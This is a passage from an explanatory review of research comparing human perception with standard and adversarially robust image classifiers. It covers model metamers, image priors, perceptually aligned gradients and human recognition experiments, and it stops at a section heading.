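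There is also evidence that attacks involve visible features. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) showed participants 200 adversarial perturbations without the original photographs. Choosing from 20 classes, participants named what was in the original photograph far more often than the 5% expected from guessing, and more often than a neural network did. The perturbations apparently work in part by masking visible features of the original object, which would mean that the attacked networks were using those features to some extent.

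### The same test on both kinds of network

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) compared images generated from two versions of ResNet-50, one standard and one adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they searched for an image that maximised the class score. Twenty-five people recruited through Prolific then sorted the images into the 12 classes, so the chance rate was 8.3%.

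People recognised images generated from the robust network about as accurately as natural photographs, but were much worse at recognising those generated from the standard network. The hypothesis predicts this difference. People chose from the same labels for both networks, so guessing by elimination is unlikely to explain it.

The images came from an evolutionary algorithm rather than from following gradients. The algorithm adjusted lists of 4,096 numbers, which a separate network trained on natural images turned into pictures. This generator is an image prior, meaning it favours natural-looking pictures, and it removed the fine-grained noise that usually appears in a standard network's images. Even so, the standard network's images were hard to recognise. The test covered only 12 classes and one network of each kind, so it is unclear how far the result applies to other networks.

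### What a network ignores

An image that maximises a class score shows what raises the score, but not what information the network discards. Suppose that one stage of a network records only how much fur and how many pointed ears an image contains. Maximising the "cat" score would fill the picture with fur and ears, and people would probably say "cat". But the network would give an ordinary picture of a cat the same score as an image with the same amount of fur and two ears in opposite corners, surrounded by noise. People might not recognise the second image.

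Model metamers reveal this second kind of difference. The name comes from vision science, where metamers are physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that people cannot tell apart. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made them for neural networks in this way:

1. Show the network a photograph and record the activity A at a chosen stage.
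2. Start a new image from random noise and record its activity A′ at the same stage.
3. Follow the gradient to change the new image so that the mismatch, $\|A-A'\|/\|A\|$, gets smaller.
4. Repeat for 24,000 steps.

Later stages get their input from the chosen stage, so their activity matches too, and the network gives the new image the same label as the photograph. Any aspect of the image that doesn't affect the chosen stage's activity can stay as random as it was in the noise. Feather and colleagues used a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and the two produced far more similar activity than random pairs of images do.

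A metamer test is more demanding than a test with class-maximising images, because people can recognise a metamer only if the network has recorded the information they need to recognise the object. But a network that copied its input from stage to stage without processing it would pass perfectly, because its metamers would be identical to the photographs. Feather and colleagues therefore treat a failure as informative but conclude little from a pass alone.

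The researchers ran the experiments on Mechanical Turk, with about 20 people in each. The stimuli came from 400 photographs, 25 for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle and truck. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and the participant then clicked on one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. To screen out inattentive participants, the researchers included 16 trials that showed one of the icons, and dropped anyone who got more than one wrong. With ordinary photographs, participants did at least as well as people in an earlier laboratory version, who were right 88.8% of the time.

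People's recognition of metamers from ten standard networks fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the last stages. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern. The networks gave these images the same labels as the original photographs.

Feather and colleagues also tested two possible reasons why people fail to recognise the metamers. Networks trained without labels had the same problem, so learning to predict labels can't be the only reason. Training networks on pictures with altered textures, which makes them rely more on shape, didn't help either, so the preference for texture described in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* isn't enough to explain the problem.

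By its late stages, a standard network responds to some noise-like images almost exactly as it does to photographs of dogs or trucks. This could mean that it classifies photographs by patterns people cannot see, or that it detects visible features in a way that unnatural images can trigger without containing those features, as the accounts based on interference and off-manifold directions suggest.

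### Metamers from robust networks

Feather and colleagues repeated the experiment with five adversarially trained networks, which differed in architecture and training budget. People recognised the metamers of all five significantly more often than those of the standard versions. Adversarial training did not guarantee this improvement, because it does not directly make a network use the features that people need to recognise an image.

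The late-stage metamers of the robust networks were still harder to recognise than photographs. According to Feather and colleagues, the recognition rates also overstate how recognisable the metamers are, because people choosing among 16 options can score above chance even on severely distorted images. This doesn't explain the robust networks' advantage over standard networks, since participants chose from the same 16 icons in both cases.

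To find out what caused the improvement, Feather and colleagues trained other networks on images with random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones. These networks' metamers were not as recognisable, so training on altered images was not enough by itself. But random changes are a much weaker form of training than adversarial changes of the same size. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) reports that ordinary classifiers can generate recognisable images after training with random noise, if the noise is strong enough. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found perceptually aligned gradients with randomized smoothing, which relies on noise too. Adversarial training seems to be an efficient way to get recognisable images, but not the only one.

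Feather and colleagues also tested whether smoothing alone would make the standard networks' metamers recognisable. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels made a standard AlexNet's metamers easier to recognise, but they were still harder to recognise than those of an adversarially trained AlexNet.

### More robust does not mean more recognisable

Feather and colleagues found that more robust networks tended to have more recognisable metamers from the final stage, with a correlation of 0.73 across 26 standard and robust networks. Most of this correlation came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. A moderate correlation could easily go undetected with so few networks, but robustness clearly left much of the variation in recognition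 unexplained.

Two modified versions of AlexNet also differed in how often people recognised their metamers, although they were about equally robust, and more robust than an ordinary AlexNet. LowpassAlexNet blurs its internal signals slightly before reducing their resolution, which prevents fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns. VOneAlexNet begins with fixed filters modelled on the first visual area of the primate brain and adds noise to their output during training. People recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much more often than VOneAlexNet's, especially those from the middle stages.

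These results count against a simple version of the hypothesis, that the more a network resists attacks, the more it relies on features people can see. Adversarial training changes what a network represents, but accuracy under attack is a poor measure of that change.

Feather and colleagues gave the metamers to other networks, which performed much like people. These networks generally mislabelled the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50 and did better with those of adversarially trained networks. Across 219 stages of different networks, when people recognised a stage's metamers, other networks tended to label them correctly too.

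Standard networks mostly could not recognise each other's metamers, which counts against the view that they differ from people mainly because they share useful features that people cannot see. A metamer reproduces all of a stage's activity, including its response to any such features, so other standard networks should have been able to use those features if they were really in the image. Much of what makes these images unrecognisable must therefore be peculiar to one network. Feather and colleagues conclude that adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities. Noise-like metamers are thus not good evidence for shared invisible features, but the result doesn't rule out such features in photographs, for which the experiments with mislabelled images remain the best evidence.

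### Stretching an image while keeping its score

Metamers match a photograph at one stage as closely as possible. Tausani and colleagues did almost the opposite with a method they call Stretch-and-Squeeze. Starting from a reference image $x^{*}$, it looks for an image x that differs from the reference as much as possible at a chosen stage k, but has nearly the same score s for the class:

$$\text{maximise } \|a_k(x)-a_k(x^{*})\|_2\quad\text{and}\quad\text{minimise } |s(x)-s(x^{*})|$$

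Here $a_k$ is the activity at stage k, and stage 0 is the pixels. No image is best on both criteria, so the method keeps images that cannot be improved on one criterion without getting worse on the other.

The changes depended on which stage the researchers stretched. In the robust ResNet-50, stretching the pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast, stretching a middle stage changed texture and colour, and stretching a deep stage altered the viewpoint or produced several copies of the object.

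The 25 people on Prolific also sorted these stretched images, which all started from natural photographs. They recognised the robust network's images more often than the standard network's at every stage, but the gap narrowed with depth. The robust network's images were easiest to recognise after stretching the pixels and became harder at deeper stages, while the standard network's images were easiest after stretching the deep stage.

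Tausani and colleagues conclude that adversarial training with an ℓ2 limit brings a network closer to people in how it handles pixel changes, but does not make its more abstract tolerances easier for people to understand. This fits the training goal, which concerns only small pixel changes. Testing only class-maximising images would not have revealed the remaining difference between the network and people, because people named those images about as well as photographs.

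The method does not keep the class score exactly constant. In a related test on the robust network that started from class-maximising images, stretching the pixels lowered the score by about a third on average. People may therefore have found some stretched images hard to recognise partly because those images were also weaker examples of the class for the network.

The decline with depth may also be specific to the ℓ2 norm. When Tausani and colleagues stretched images for a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ∞ limit, other ℓ∞-robust networks labelled the images from deeper stages at least as well as those from earlier stages. Robust networks are reasonable stand-ins for people, because their pattern of successes closely matched people's in the main experiment, but no people labelled the ℓ∞ images.

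## Whether generated images show the classifier or the method that made them

Optimising an image to raise a standard classifier's score for a class tends to produce a noisy image. Researchers usually treat the noise as evidence of which features the classifier uses, but it might come from the optimisation method instead. The optimiser accepts any image that raises the score, and far more of those images look like static than like photographs.

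### Two readings of a noisy image

Suppose a classifier's dog score is a weighted sum of 101 patterns. One is the outline of a dog, which people can see, and it has a weight of 3. The other 100 are faint patterns with a weight of 1 each. The outline is 10 units stronger in photographs of dogs than in other photographs, and each faint pattern is 0.01 units stronger. The outline therefore adds 30 points to a typical dog's score and the faint patterns together add 1, so this classifier recognises dogs almost entirely by their outline.

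Gradient ascent still produces mostly noise. Under an ℓ2 limit, the most effective change is proportional to the weights, so the outline gets 9/109 of the squared change, or about 8%, and the faint patterns get the other 92%. For a second classifier that gave the outline no weight, the whole change would go into the faint patterns. The two images would look much alike, although only the first classifier relies on the visible outline.

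Keeping the search within the range of real photographs would distinguish the two classifiers. If no faint pattern may grow by more than 0.01, the first classifier's image still gains an outline, while the second's gains nothing people can see. This works only if the restriction contains no information about dogs, because otherwise an outline could appear in both images.

### How image priors work

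The simplest image priors add a penalty to the search, which then maximises

$$s_y(x)-\lambda R(x)$$

where $s_y$ is the score for the chosen class, R measures how unnatural the image looks and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Static has large differences almost everywhere, while a patch of even colour has almost none.

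*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) describes several alternatives. Some methods blur the image between steps, or shift it slightly so that a pattern has to keep its effect when it moves. Others build the image from waves of different frequencies and adjust the waves instead of the pixels. One of these, MACO, fixes the strength of each frequency at a value typical of photographs and changes only how the waves line up.

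Another approach optimises the image at several resolutions at once. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) write the image as a sum of components $P_r$, which range from a single pixel to the full 224 × 224:

$$x=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_{r}\text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

The tanh function keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. Any image that ordinary optimisation can reach is still possible, but broad patterns now grow faster than static. If each value in the 28 × 28 component fills a block of 8 × 8 pixels, its gradient is the sum of the gradients of those 64 pixels. That sum is 64 times as large as a single pixel's gradient if the gradients all have the same sign, but only about 8 times as large if their signs are random.

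Trained generators, like the one Tausani and colleagues used, are the most restrictive priors. People still had trouble recognising the standard network's images in that experiment, so a natural-image prior is not always enough to make images recognisable.

### Recognisable images without adversarial training

Fort and Whitaker used CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. It converts both into lists of 512 numbers, which should be similar when the caption fits the image. None of the CLIP models had adversarial training, and no generator was involved. The procedure was:

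1. Convert a description, such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", into its 512 numbers.
2. Add up the components at all resolutions to get an image.
3. Make 32 copies, shift each by up to 56 pixels in each direction, and add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.
4. Calculate how changes to each component would bring the copies closer to the description, averaging over three CLIP models.
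5. Adjust all the components together, and repeat for 100 steps.

The results include recognisable volcanoes, street scenes and national flags. When Fort and Whitaker optimised the pixels directly, they got noise. Shifting the image, adding noise and using three models instead of one gave it some structure, but it became coherent only when they also used several resolutions. The power in the finished images fell roughly with the square of the frequency, as it does in photographs.

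A preference for broad patterns contains no information about what Iceland or the Swiss flag looks like, so that information must have come from CLIP. Fort and Whitaker argue that many images, some natural and some noise-like, fit the same 512 numbers, and that the search method determines which kind appears. If so, a noisy image is weak evidence that a model lacks visible features.

Fort and Whitaker's experiment does not settle the question for standard classifiers. CLIP is trained on captions, which can mention the weather, setting and style of a picture, so it may learn visible details that a network trained on 1,000 labels could ignore. Some CLIP models also worked badly for no obvious reason, and Fort and Whitaker show example images but do not measure how often people recognise them. A more direct test would be to apply the same procedure to a standard and a robust ResNet-50 and ask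 people what the resulting images show.

Görgün and colleagues did use standard ImageNet classifiers. Their method, VITAL, doesn't try to maximise the class score. It looks for an image that produces the same overall pattern of activity as real photographs of the class:

1. Choose 50 training photographs of the class at random.
2. Record the activity they produce at several stages of the network. For each channel (a set of units that respond to the same pattern in different places), sort the values from lowest to highest and average them over the photographs.
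3. Start from a random image, sort its activity in the same way, and change the image to bring each value closer to the average value of the same rank.
4. Apply mild penalties for roughness and extreme pixel values.

Sorting discards position, so the method matches how much of each pattern the photographs contain but not where it appears. Görgün and colleagues generated three images for each of the 1,000 classes and used a CLIP model to classify them. The table shows how often CLIP and the classifier itself chose the intended class for images generated from a standard ResNet-50.

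| Method | Correct according to the ResNet-50 | Correct according to CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting waves (Fourier) | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion, which matches average activity | 100.0% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

The first column shows that an image can be unrecognisable simply because the search failed. The ResNet-50 did not assign most of the Fourier and MACO images to the intended class, so they are poor evidence of what it classifies as that class. DeepInversion's images are better evidence, because the ResNet-50 assigned all of them to the intended class, while CLIP recognised fewer than a third.

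In a study with 58 participants, people also rated VITAL's images as better matches for a class name than images from the other methods. When participants described an image without seeing the name, their descriptions were closer to the correct class for VITAL's images.

### What the prior may add

VITAL has a weakness as evidence about the classifier, because it uses 50 photographs of the class it depicts. Matching activity at an early stage of the network can reproduce the colours and textures of those photographs, even if later stages don't use them.

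One variation of the method suggests that this happens. In it, Görgün and colleagues weighted each part of the activity by how much it contributed to the class score. For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the weighted version mostly showed the cap and the colour of the spores. The ordinary version showed more of the mushroom, which Görgün and colleagues acknowledge made it easier for people to understand but less faithful to what the network used.

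Researchers could measure what the prior contributes by running the same procedure on a network that cannot have learned what the class looks like, such as one with random weights or one trained on shuffled labels. If people recognised 40% of the images from that network and 65% of those from the normally trained one, only the 25-point difference would be evidence about what the normally trained network had learned.

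This test would not be enough for trained generators, which can fill in missing parts. A generator has no information about which class the search is aiming for, so with a random network it would produce the wrong objects. But if a classifier responds only to fur, the generator may produce a whole animal, because fur in photographs usually belongs to one. Görgün and colleagues object that with a generator it is unclear which parts of a picture come from the network under study. Researchers could check for this with a classifier that has a known limitation, such as one trained on photographs cut into small pieces and shuffled, which should have learned little about overall shape. If whole animals still appeared, they would have come from the generator.

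Comparing two networks under the same prior avoids some of these problems. Tausani and colleagues used one generator for both kinds of ResNet-50, so the generator alone cannot explain why people recognised more of the robust network's images. The difference could still have been larger or smaller with another prior.

### How the method changes the comparison

In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) measured how much the choice of method matters. They generated "identically represented inputs", which are essentially model metamers, by minimising the usual mismatch in a network's activity g between an image x and a target photograph $x_t$, plus an extra term:

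$$\frac{\|g(x_t)-g(x)\|_2}{\|g(x_t)\|_2}+\lambda R(x)$$

They used three versions of R. The first was zero, so only the match counted. The second rewarded natural-looking images through smoothness penalties, blurring and similar methods. The third rewarded images that looked *different* from the target photograph. They measured visual similarity with LPIPS, which compares images through the early layers of a neural network and is tuned to human judgements.

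With no added term, the results agree with those of Feather and colleagues. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw each generated image and chose whether it looked more like the target photograph or the starting noise. They chose the photograph 99.5% of the time for a robust ImageNet ResNet-50 and 5.3% of the time for a standard one. Random answers would give 50%, so people consistently chose the noise for the standard network. In another task, they matched each image to one of three photographs. They were right 99.5% of the time for the robust network and 38.4% for the standard one, compared with 33% for guessing.

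Robust networks did not always give good results. On CIFAR-10, workers chose the photograph 96.0% of the time for a robust ResNet-18 but only 38.8% for a robust VGG-16, an older design. The two networks had similar accuracy under attack (50.9% and 48.4%).

Nanda and colleagues then compared the three versions of R, using LPIPS instead of human judges. The table gives the share of images that LPIPS rated closer to the photograph than to the noise.

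| Network | No added term | Natural-looking images rewarded | Difference from the photograph rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust ResNet-18 | 63.3% | 79.0% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust InceptionV3 | 23.3% | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10, robust VGG-16 | 0.3% | 41.4% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, standard ResNet-18 | 0.0% | 21.1% | 1.3% |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 | 51.0% | 45.8% | 14.0% |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 16.3% | 0.0% |

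The robust ResNet-18 leads InceptionV3 by 40 percentage points with no added term, by 14 when the search rewards natural-looking images, and not at all when it rewards difference. The robust VGG-16 looks no better than a standard network in the first column and clearly better in the second. A ranking of networks therefore means little unless the method that produced the images is reported with it.

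The last column seems to show that even robust networks treat some images as equivalent to a photograph when people would see no resemblance. This is uncertain because LPIPS was used both to guide the search and to measure the result. LPIPS relies on a neural network, so the search may partly have found images that LPIPS scores wrongly. The printed examples do look very different from their targets, but the workers judged only images made with no added term. In the first comparison, LPIPS rated only 53.6% of the robust ResNet-50's images as closer to the photograph, compared with 99.5% for the workers, and results varied widely between versions of LPIPS.

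Nanda and colleagues recommend using no added term when comparing networks, because rewarding natural-looking images inflates their scores and rewarding difference gives nearly all of them poor scores. This is sensible for comparisons because it treats every network alike. But the search can still use shortcuts in pixel space, so a poor score doesn't show that a network ignores visible features.

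### Visible features without a prior

Averaging the adversarial perturbations of many networks is a way to look for visible features without favouring natural-looking images. If each perturbation combines a visible pattern shared by all the networks with noise specific to one network, averaging should keep the pattern and cancel much of the noise. With 270 independent networks, the noise would shrink by a factor of about 16, so a pattern a tenth as strong as the noise in a single perturbation would be about 1.6 times as strong as the noise left in the average.

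*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* averaged adversarial perturbations from 270 ImageNet networks. For each of 200 photographs, it made ten copies with slight random noise, attacked every copy with every network, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations. The averages often showed the outline of the original object with light and dark reversed, so adding them to the photograph reduced the object's contrast.

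In the recognition test on these averaged perturbations, groups of twelve people labelled 50 each and chose the right class out of 20 for 80.7% of them. The researchers did not test people on perturbations from a single network. A VGG-16 classifier labelled about 5% of those correctly, which is what guessing would give, and between 38% and 56% of the averaged ones, depending on the attack.

The visible part of the perturbation also caused much of the loss in accuracy. Four test networks, which had not contributed to the averages, labelled 81.8% of the unaltered photographs correctly. When the researchers applied only the part of the perturbation that lay on the object, accuracy fell to between 32% and 37%. With only the part on the background, it fell to between 61% and 69%, even though the background covered a larger area. The outlines still appeared, though less clearly, when the researchers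 left out the random noise, so the noise did not create them.

This is good evidence that standard networks respond to visible parts of objects. It doesn't show how much any one network relies on them, because averaging removes whatever is specific to that network, including invisible features it may use. Standard networks could also share invisible features located on the object, and the test on object and background would count these as visible.

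The researchers' own results cast doubt on their suggestion that visible features in perturbations partly explain the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a network learned from mislabelled images. When they attacked towards a chosen class, recognisable features appeared mainly for similar pairs of classes, such as a hen that gained a cock's red crest. For very different pairs, such as a car and a snake, the features tended to cancel out. Most of the random pairs in the mislabelled images were probably not very similar.

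*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* tested whether non-robust features are connected to robust ones. As Ilyas and colleagues had done, the researchers trained a network on photographs with random wrong labels, each altered slightly to match its label, so that only non-robust features predicted the label. They then tested the network on images rebuilt from a robust network, in which only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the network would do no better than guessing.

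The network did better on CIFAR-10, with 21% to 23% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. To rule out help from faint visible clues, the researchers trained a second network with labels swapped in a fixed pattern, which makes the visible content misleading, as in the next-class experiment. That network scored 11% to 14% on the same images. On the nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives 11%, the first network scored 24% to 31% and the second 22% to 24%.

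The researchers conclude that many non-robust features respond to small parts of larger visible patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose. The ImageNet results support this conclusion better than the CIFAR-10 results, where the second network barely beat chance. Rebuilding the images may also leave some non-robust patterns in them, which would explain, without any entanglement, the fragility that Crawford and colleagues found.

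Another comparison in the same experiment tests the hypothesis more directly. The researchers gave the rebuilt images to a standard ResNet-50, which labelled 94.1% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly. It scored 69.2% on images rebuilt from a network with an ℓ2 training budget of 0.5, and 56.3% when the budget was 1. A network that ignored the features used by robust networks would score about 10%. On images rebuilt from another standard network, the ResNet-50 scored 58.3%, less than it did with the budget of 0.5. Standard networks thus seem to share robust features at least as much as non-robust ones.

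### Do recognisable gradients go with robustness?

If generated images are recognisable partly because of the search that produced them, a network's gradients may become recognisable for reasons that have little to do with resisting attacks. Researchers have tested both whether training a network to resist attacks makes its gradients recognisable and whether training it to have recognisable gradients makes it resist attacks.

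Kaur and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 trained on photographs with random noise and made robust by randomized smoothing. They used projected gradient descent to move photographs towards other classes, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step. After 300 steps, with an ℓ2 limit of 40, the images showed clear features of the new class, although the network had never trained on adversarial examples. Strong noise tended to produce one coherent object, while weak noise tended to produce scattered parts. Kaur and colleagues judged the images by eye, without a recognition test.

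Smoothing also blurs the line between the classifier and the method. The smoothed classifier's score is an average over noisy copies of the image, so its gradient is an average of gradients from the underlying network. Fort and Whitaker's procedure also averages gradients over noisy copies, but describes the noise as part of the search. The same calculation can therefore count as a more robust classifier or as a better way to draw images from an ordinary one. (Kaur and colleagues' network had at least trained on noisy images, so its recognisable gradients may not come from averaging alone.)

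Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the other direction. They trained networks to have recognisable gradients, using only unaltered images, and then measured their robustness. Their training goal was

$$L(x,y)+\lambda\sum_{t}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x s_t(x),\,g_t(x)\big)\Big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is small when the gradient of each class score $s_t$ points in the same direction as a target $g_t$. In the simplest version, the target was the difference between the current image and one arbitrary photograph of class t. In the best version, the target was a diffusion model's estimate of which changes would make the image more typical of class t, rather than of images in general.

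A standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 labelled no images correctly under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Training with targets from the diffusion model raised accuracy under this attack to 55.4%, close to the 60.8% from adversarial training with the same kind of limit. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, accuracy rose to 24.0%, compared with 37.6% for adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 93.6% to 78.6%. When Ganz and colleagues gave the second term more weight, both the classifier's gradients and its robustness improved.

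It is less clear that the networks became robust because their gradients matched human perception. Accuracy under the ℓ2 attack was 46.6% even when the target for each class was a single arbitrary photograph. Following such a gradient only fades one picture into another, which hardly requires the network to have learned which features define a class. The robustness may instead come from replacing noisy gradients with smoother ones. Training with smooth but meaningless targets would help distinguish these explanations.

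Recognisable gradients can also occur with very little robustness. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) describes networks trained on CIFAR-10 against attacks of different sizes. When the training attacks were limited to 1/255, the network's gradients already followed the objects in the images, and large alterations to the images turned cats into dogs and frogs into deer. Yet this network labelled only 4.5% of images correctly under an attack of 8/255, compared with 47.4% for a network trained against attacks of that size.

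Sandoval-Segura (2022), in *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients*, concludes from such results that recognisable gradients do not guarantee robustness. This is true for large attacks, but the weakly trained network was still far more robust than a standard one, scoring 34.3% against 0.01% under an attack of 4/255. The findings are consistent if a small amount of robustness is enough to make gradients recognisable and further training mainly increases the size of the attacks a network can withstand. The off-manifold account of Srinivas and colleagues would explain this if even weak adversarial training removes much of the sensitivity to changes that never occur in photographs.

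The network given weak adversarial training also lost no accuracy, labelling 90.95% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 90.88% for the standard network. Whatever made the standard network's gradients noisy therefore did not measurably improve its accuracy on ordinary photographs. However, 90.88% is low for a standard network on CIFAR-10, where Ilyas and colleagues reached 95.3%. A better-trained standard network might have lost more accuracy from even weak adversarial training, but Aggarwal and colleagues did not test one.

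## Whether people and robust classifiers respond to the same changes and draw the same boundaries

People can name many of the images that researchers generate from a robust classifier, so the classifier must respond to some features that people recognise. To test how far this overlap goes, some researchers alter photographs in ways that change a robust network's answer, and they find that people's answers largely follow. Others create images on which two networks disagree and check which network people agree with. When both are leading robust networks, people are about as likely to agree with one as with the other.

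### Changing what people see

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs until a network changed its answer, then asked people on Mechanical Turk what the photographs showed. They used four versions of ResNet-50, one standard and three adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The photographs came from nine broad animal groups, such as dogs, birds and crabs. Each altered photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then chose one of nine labels, so guessing would be right 11% of the time. The researchers used trials showing only a blue circle or triangle to estimate how often each of the 119 participants answered at random, and corrected the results for it.

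The main results are for changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 30. This is ten times the budget used to train the most effective network and about five times the largest ℓ2 change that an attack limited to 4/255 can make, so people can often see that the photograph has been changed. Gaziv and colleagues call such changes small because random noise of the same size does not stop people from recognising an object, and because two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130.

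In one experiment, the search altered each photograph to move it away from its correct label and towards whichever other label was easiest to reach. When the network trained with a budget of 3 guided the search, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. Changes of the same size had very little effect on people when the standard network guided the search, although much smaller changes are enough to fool standard networks.

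Someone who could no longer make out the animal and picked a label at random would be wrong 89% of the time, so the 90% figure does not show that people saw the same class as the network. To test this, the researchers also moved each photograph towards one particular class, for example from dog to bird. With changes of size 30 guided by the same robust network, people chose the intended class 60% of the time. The standard network's changes did not push people towards the intended class at all. Mixing in a real photograph of that class within the same limit did not either, so the robust network's changes were a much more efficient way to make a dog look like a bird.

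The effect did not depend much on the starting image. People chose the intended class 51% of the time when the search started from animal photographs unlike those in ImageNet, 55% when it started from assorted pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% when it started from random noise. For some classes, the images made from noise were often unconvincing, so people may have chosen partly by elimination. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people failed to recognize the original animal, so brief viewing does not explain their errors.

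Gaziv and colleagues also compared how sensitive people and networks are to image changes. The search for these changes used one network's gradients and could not use a human brain's, so comparing people with that network would be unfair. The researchers compared them with a second robust network, trained the same way from a different random starting point, that had no part in making the images. People needed changes about twice as large as this network did to reach the same error rate. People therefore seem to respond to many of the same changes as a robust network, but less strongly.

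Raising the training budget from 1 to 3 increased the network's effect on people, but raising it to 10 made the network less efficient at disrupting their answers. Feather and colleagues similarly found that extra robustness did not reliably make metamers more recognisable.

All these experiments used changes generated using the network, so they cannot reveal changes that people respond to but a robust network does not, such as those Tramèr and colleagues made by hand to images of handwritten digits.

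### Making photographs easier to recognise

A robust network that can make a dog look like a bird should also be able to make a dog look more like a dog. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, tested this by using the gradient of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to alter photographs so that the network gave the correct class a higher score. To make the task hard, they showed 62 participants, recruited through Prolific, photographs for only 17 milliseconds each. The participants then chose from 16 kinds of animal.

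Accuracy rose from 75% with the original photographs to 84% with changes of ℓ2 size 20. It rose most for photographs that the network had initially scored low. Three ordinary photo enhancement methods, including Adobe Lightroom's automatic setting, changed the pixels more but had no significant effect, so the benefit did not come simply from better lighting or contrast. The main experiment did not include changes guided by a standard network, so it does not show that adversarial training was necessary.

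The network's score also helped predict how difficult people would find photographs that no robust network had enhanced. Given a random correct answer and a random wrong answer, the photograph behind the correct one had the higher score 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This was better than earlier measures of difficulty. Most of the other experiments with people use images that a network has altered or created, so this result extends the evidence to ordinary photographs.

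Talbot and colleagues then used robust networks to teach people unfamiliar categories: four groups of moths, four kinds of skin lesion, and healthy and precancerous colon tissue. In one version of the training, the early pictures had exaggerated features, and the exaggeration decreased as training went on. On a final test with only unaltered pictures, people who trained this way identified 58% of the moths correctly, compared with 47% for people who trained on ordinary pictures. For skin lesions, the figures were 45% and 38%. Guessing would give 25% in both tasks.

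These results are better evidence about useful features than the 17-millisecond test is. If the network had exaggerated something that does not occur in real photographs, learning to look for it would not have helped with unaltered ones. For one kind of moth, the most noticeable change was larger spots on the wings, which a person can look for on any moth. The results show that novices can use such features, but not that experts do. The benefit also depended on the order of the pictures. When the researchers shuffled the exaggerated pictures among the others, the benefit halved for moths and was no longer statistically significant for skin lesions.

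The changes may also have helped by removing distractions. In one photograph of an antelope, the network blurred or nearly erased some buffalo in the background. But strong exaggeration can also remove useful variety. It made harmless moles all look like smooth, uniform blobs.

### When an attack changes the picture

The changes in these experiments were much larger than those in ordinary tests of robustness. In the small study mentioned earlier, Bartoldson and colleagues used a standard attack with a limit of 8/255. Their CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three people labelled those 2,629 images and then the unaltered versions, while GPT-4, a language model that can process pictures, labelled only the attacked ones. On average, people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images, and every person did at least 21% worse.

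The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, or roughly 280, most labellers gave the same wrong label as the network, so the attack had effectively turned one object into another. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

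People gave the same wrong answer as the network for about 11% of the successful attacks. For 72%, people could still see the original object well enough for the image to count as valid. The network shares some weaknesses with people, but people don't make most of its errors.

Invalid images do not explain why the network does worse than people. Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises estimated human accuracy from 90.5% to 96.5% and the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. The 90.5% estimate assumes that people could correctly label every attacked image that the network got right.

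All three people were members of the research team, and seeing the attacked version of each image first may have helped them label the unaltered one. They also did not label images made to attack a standard network, so the study does not show that robustness caused the overlap. Gaziv and colleagues' experiments are better evidence for that because they compared standard and robust networks.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. A modified version called MeanSparse scored higher under AutoAttack, with 75.3%, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.1%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that MeanSparse labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, 5.9 points below the best standard network. Even the best robustness on CIFAR-10 is still well below the estimate for people.

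### Images on which two classifiers disagree

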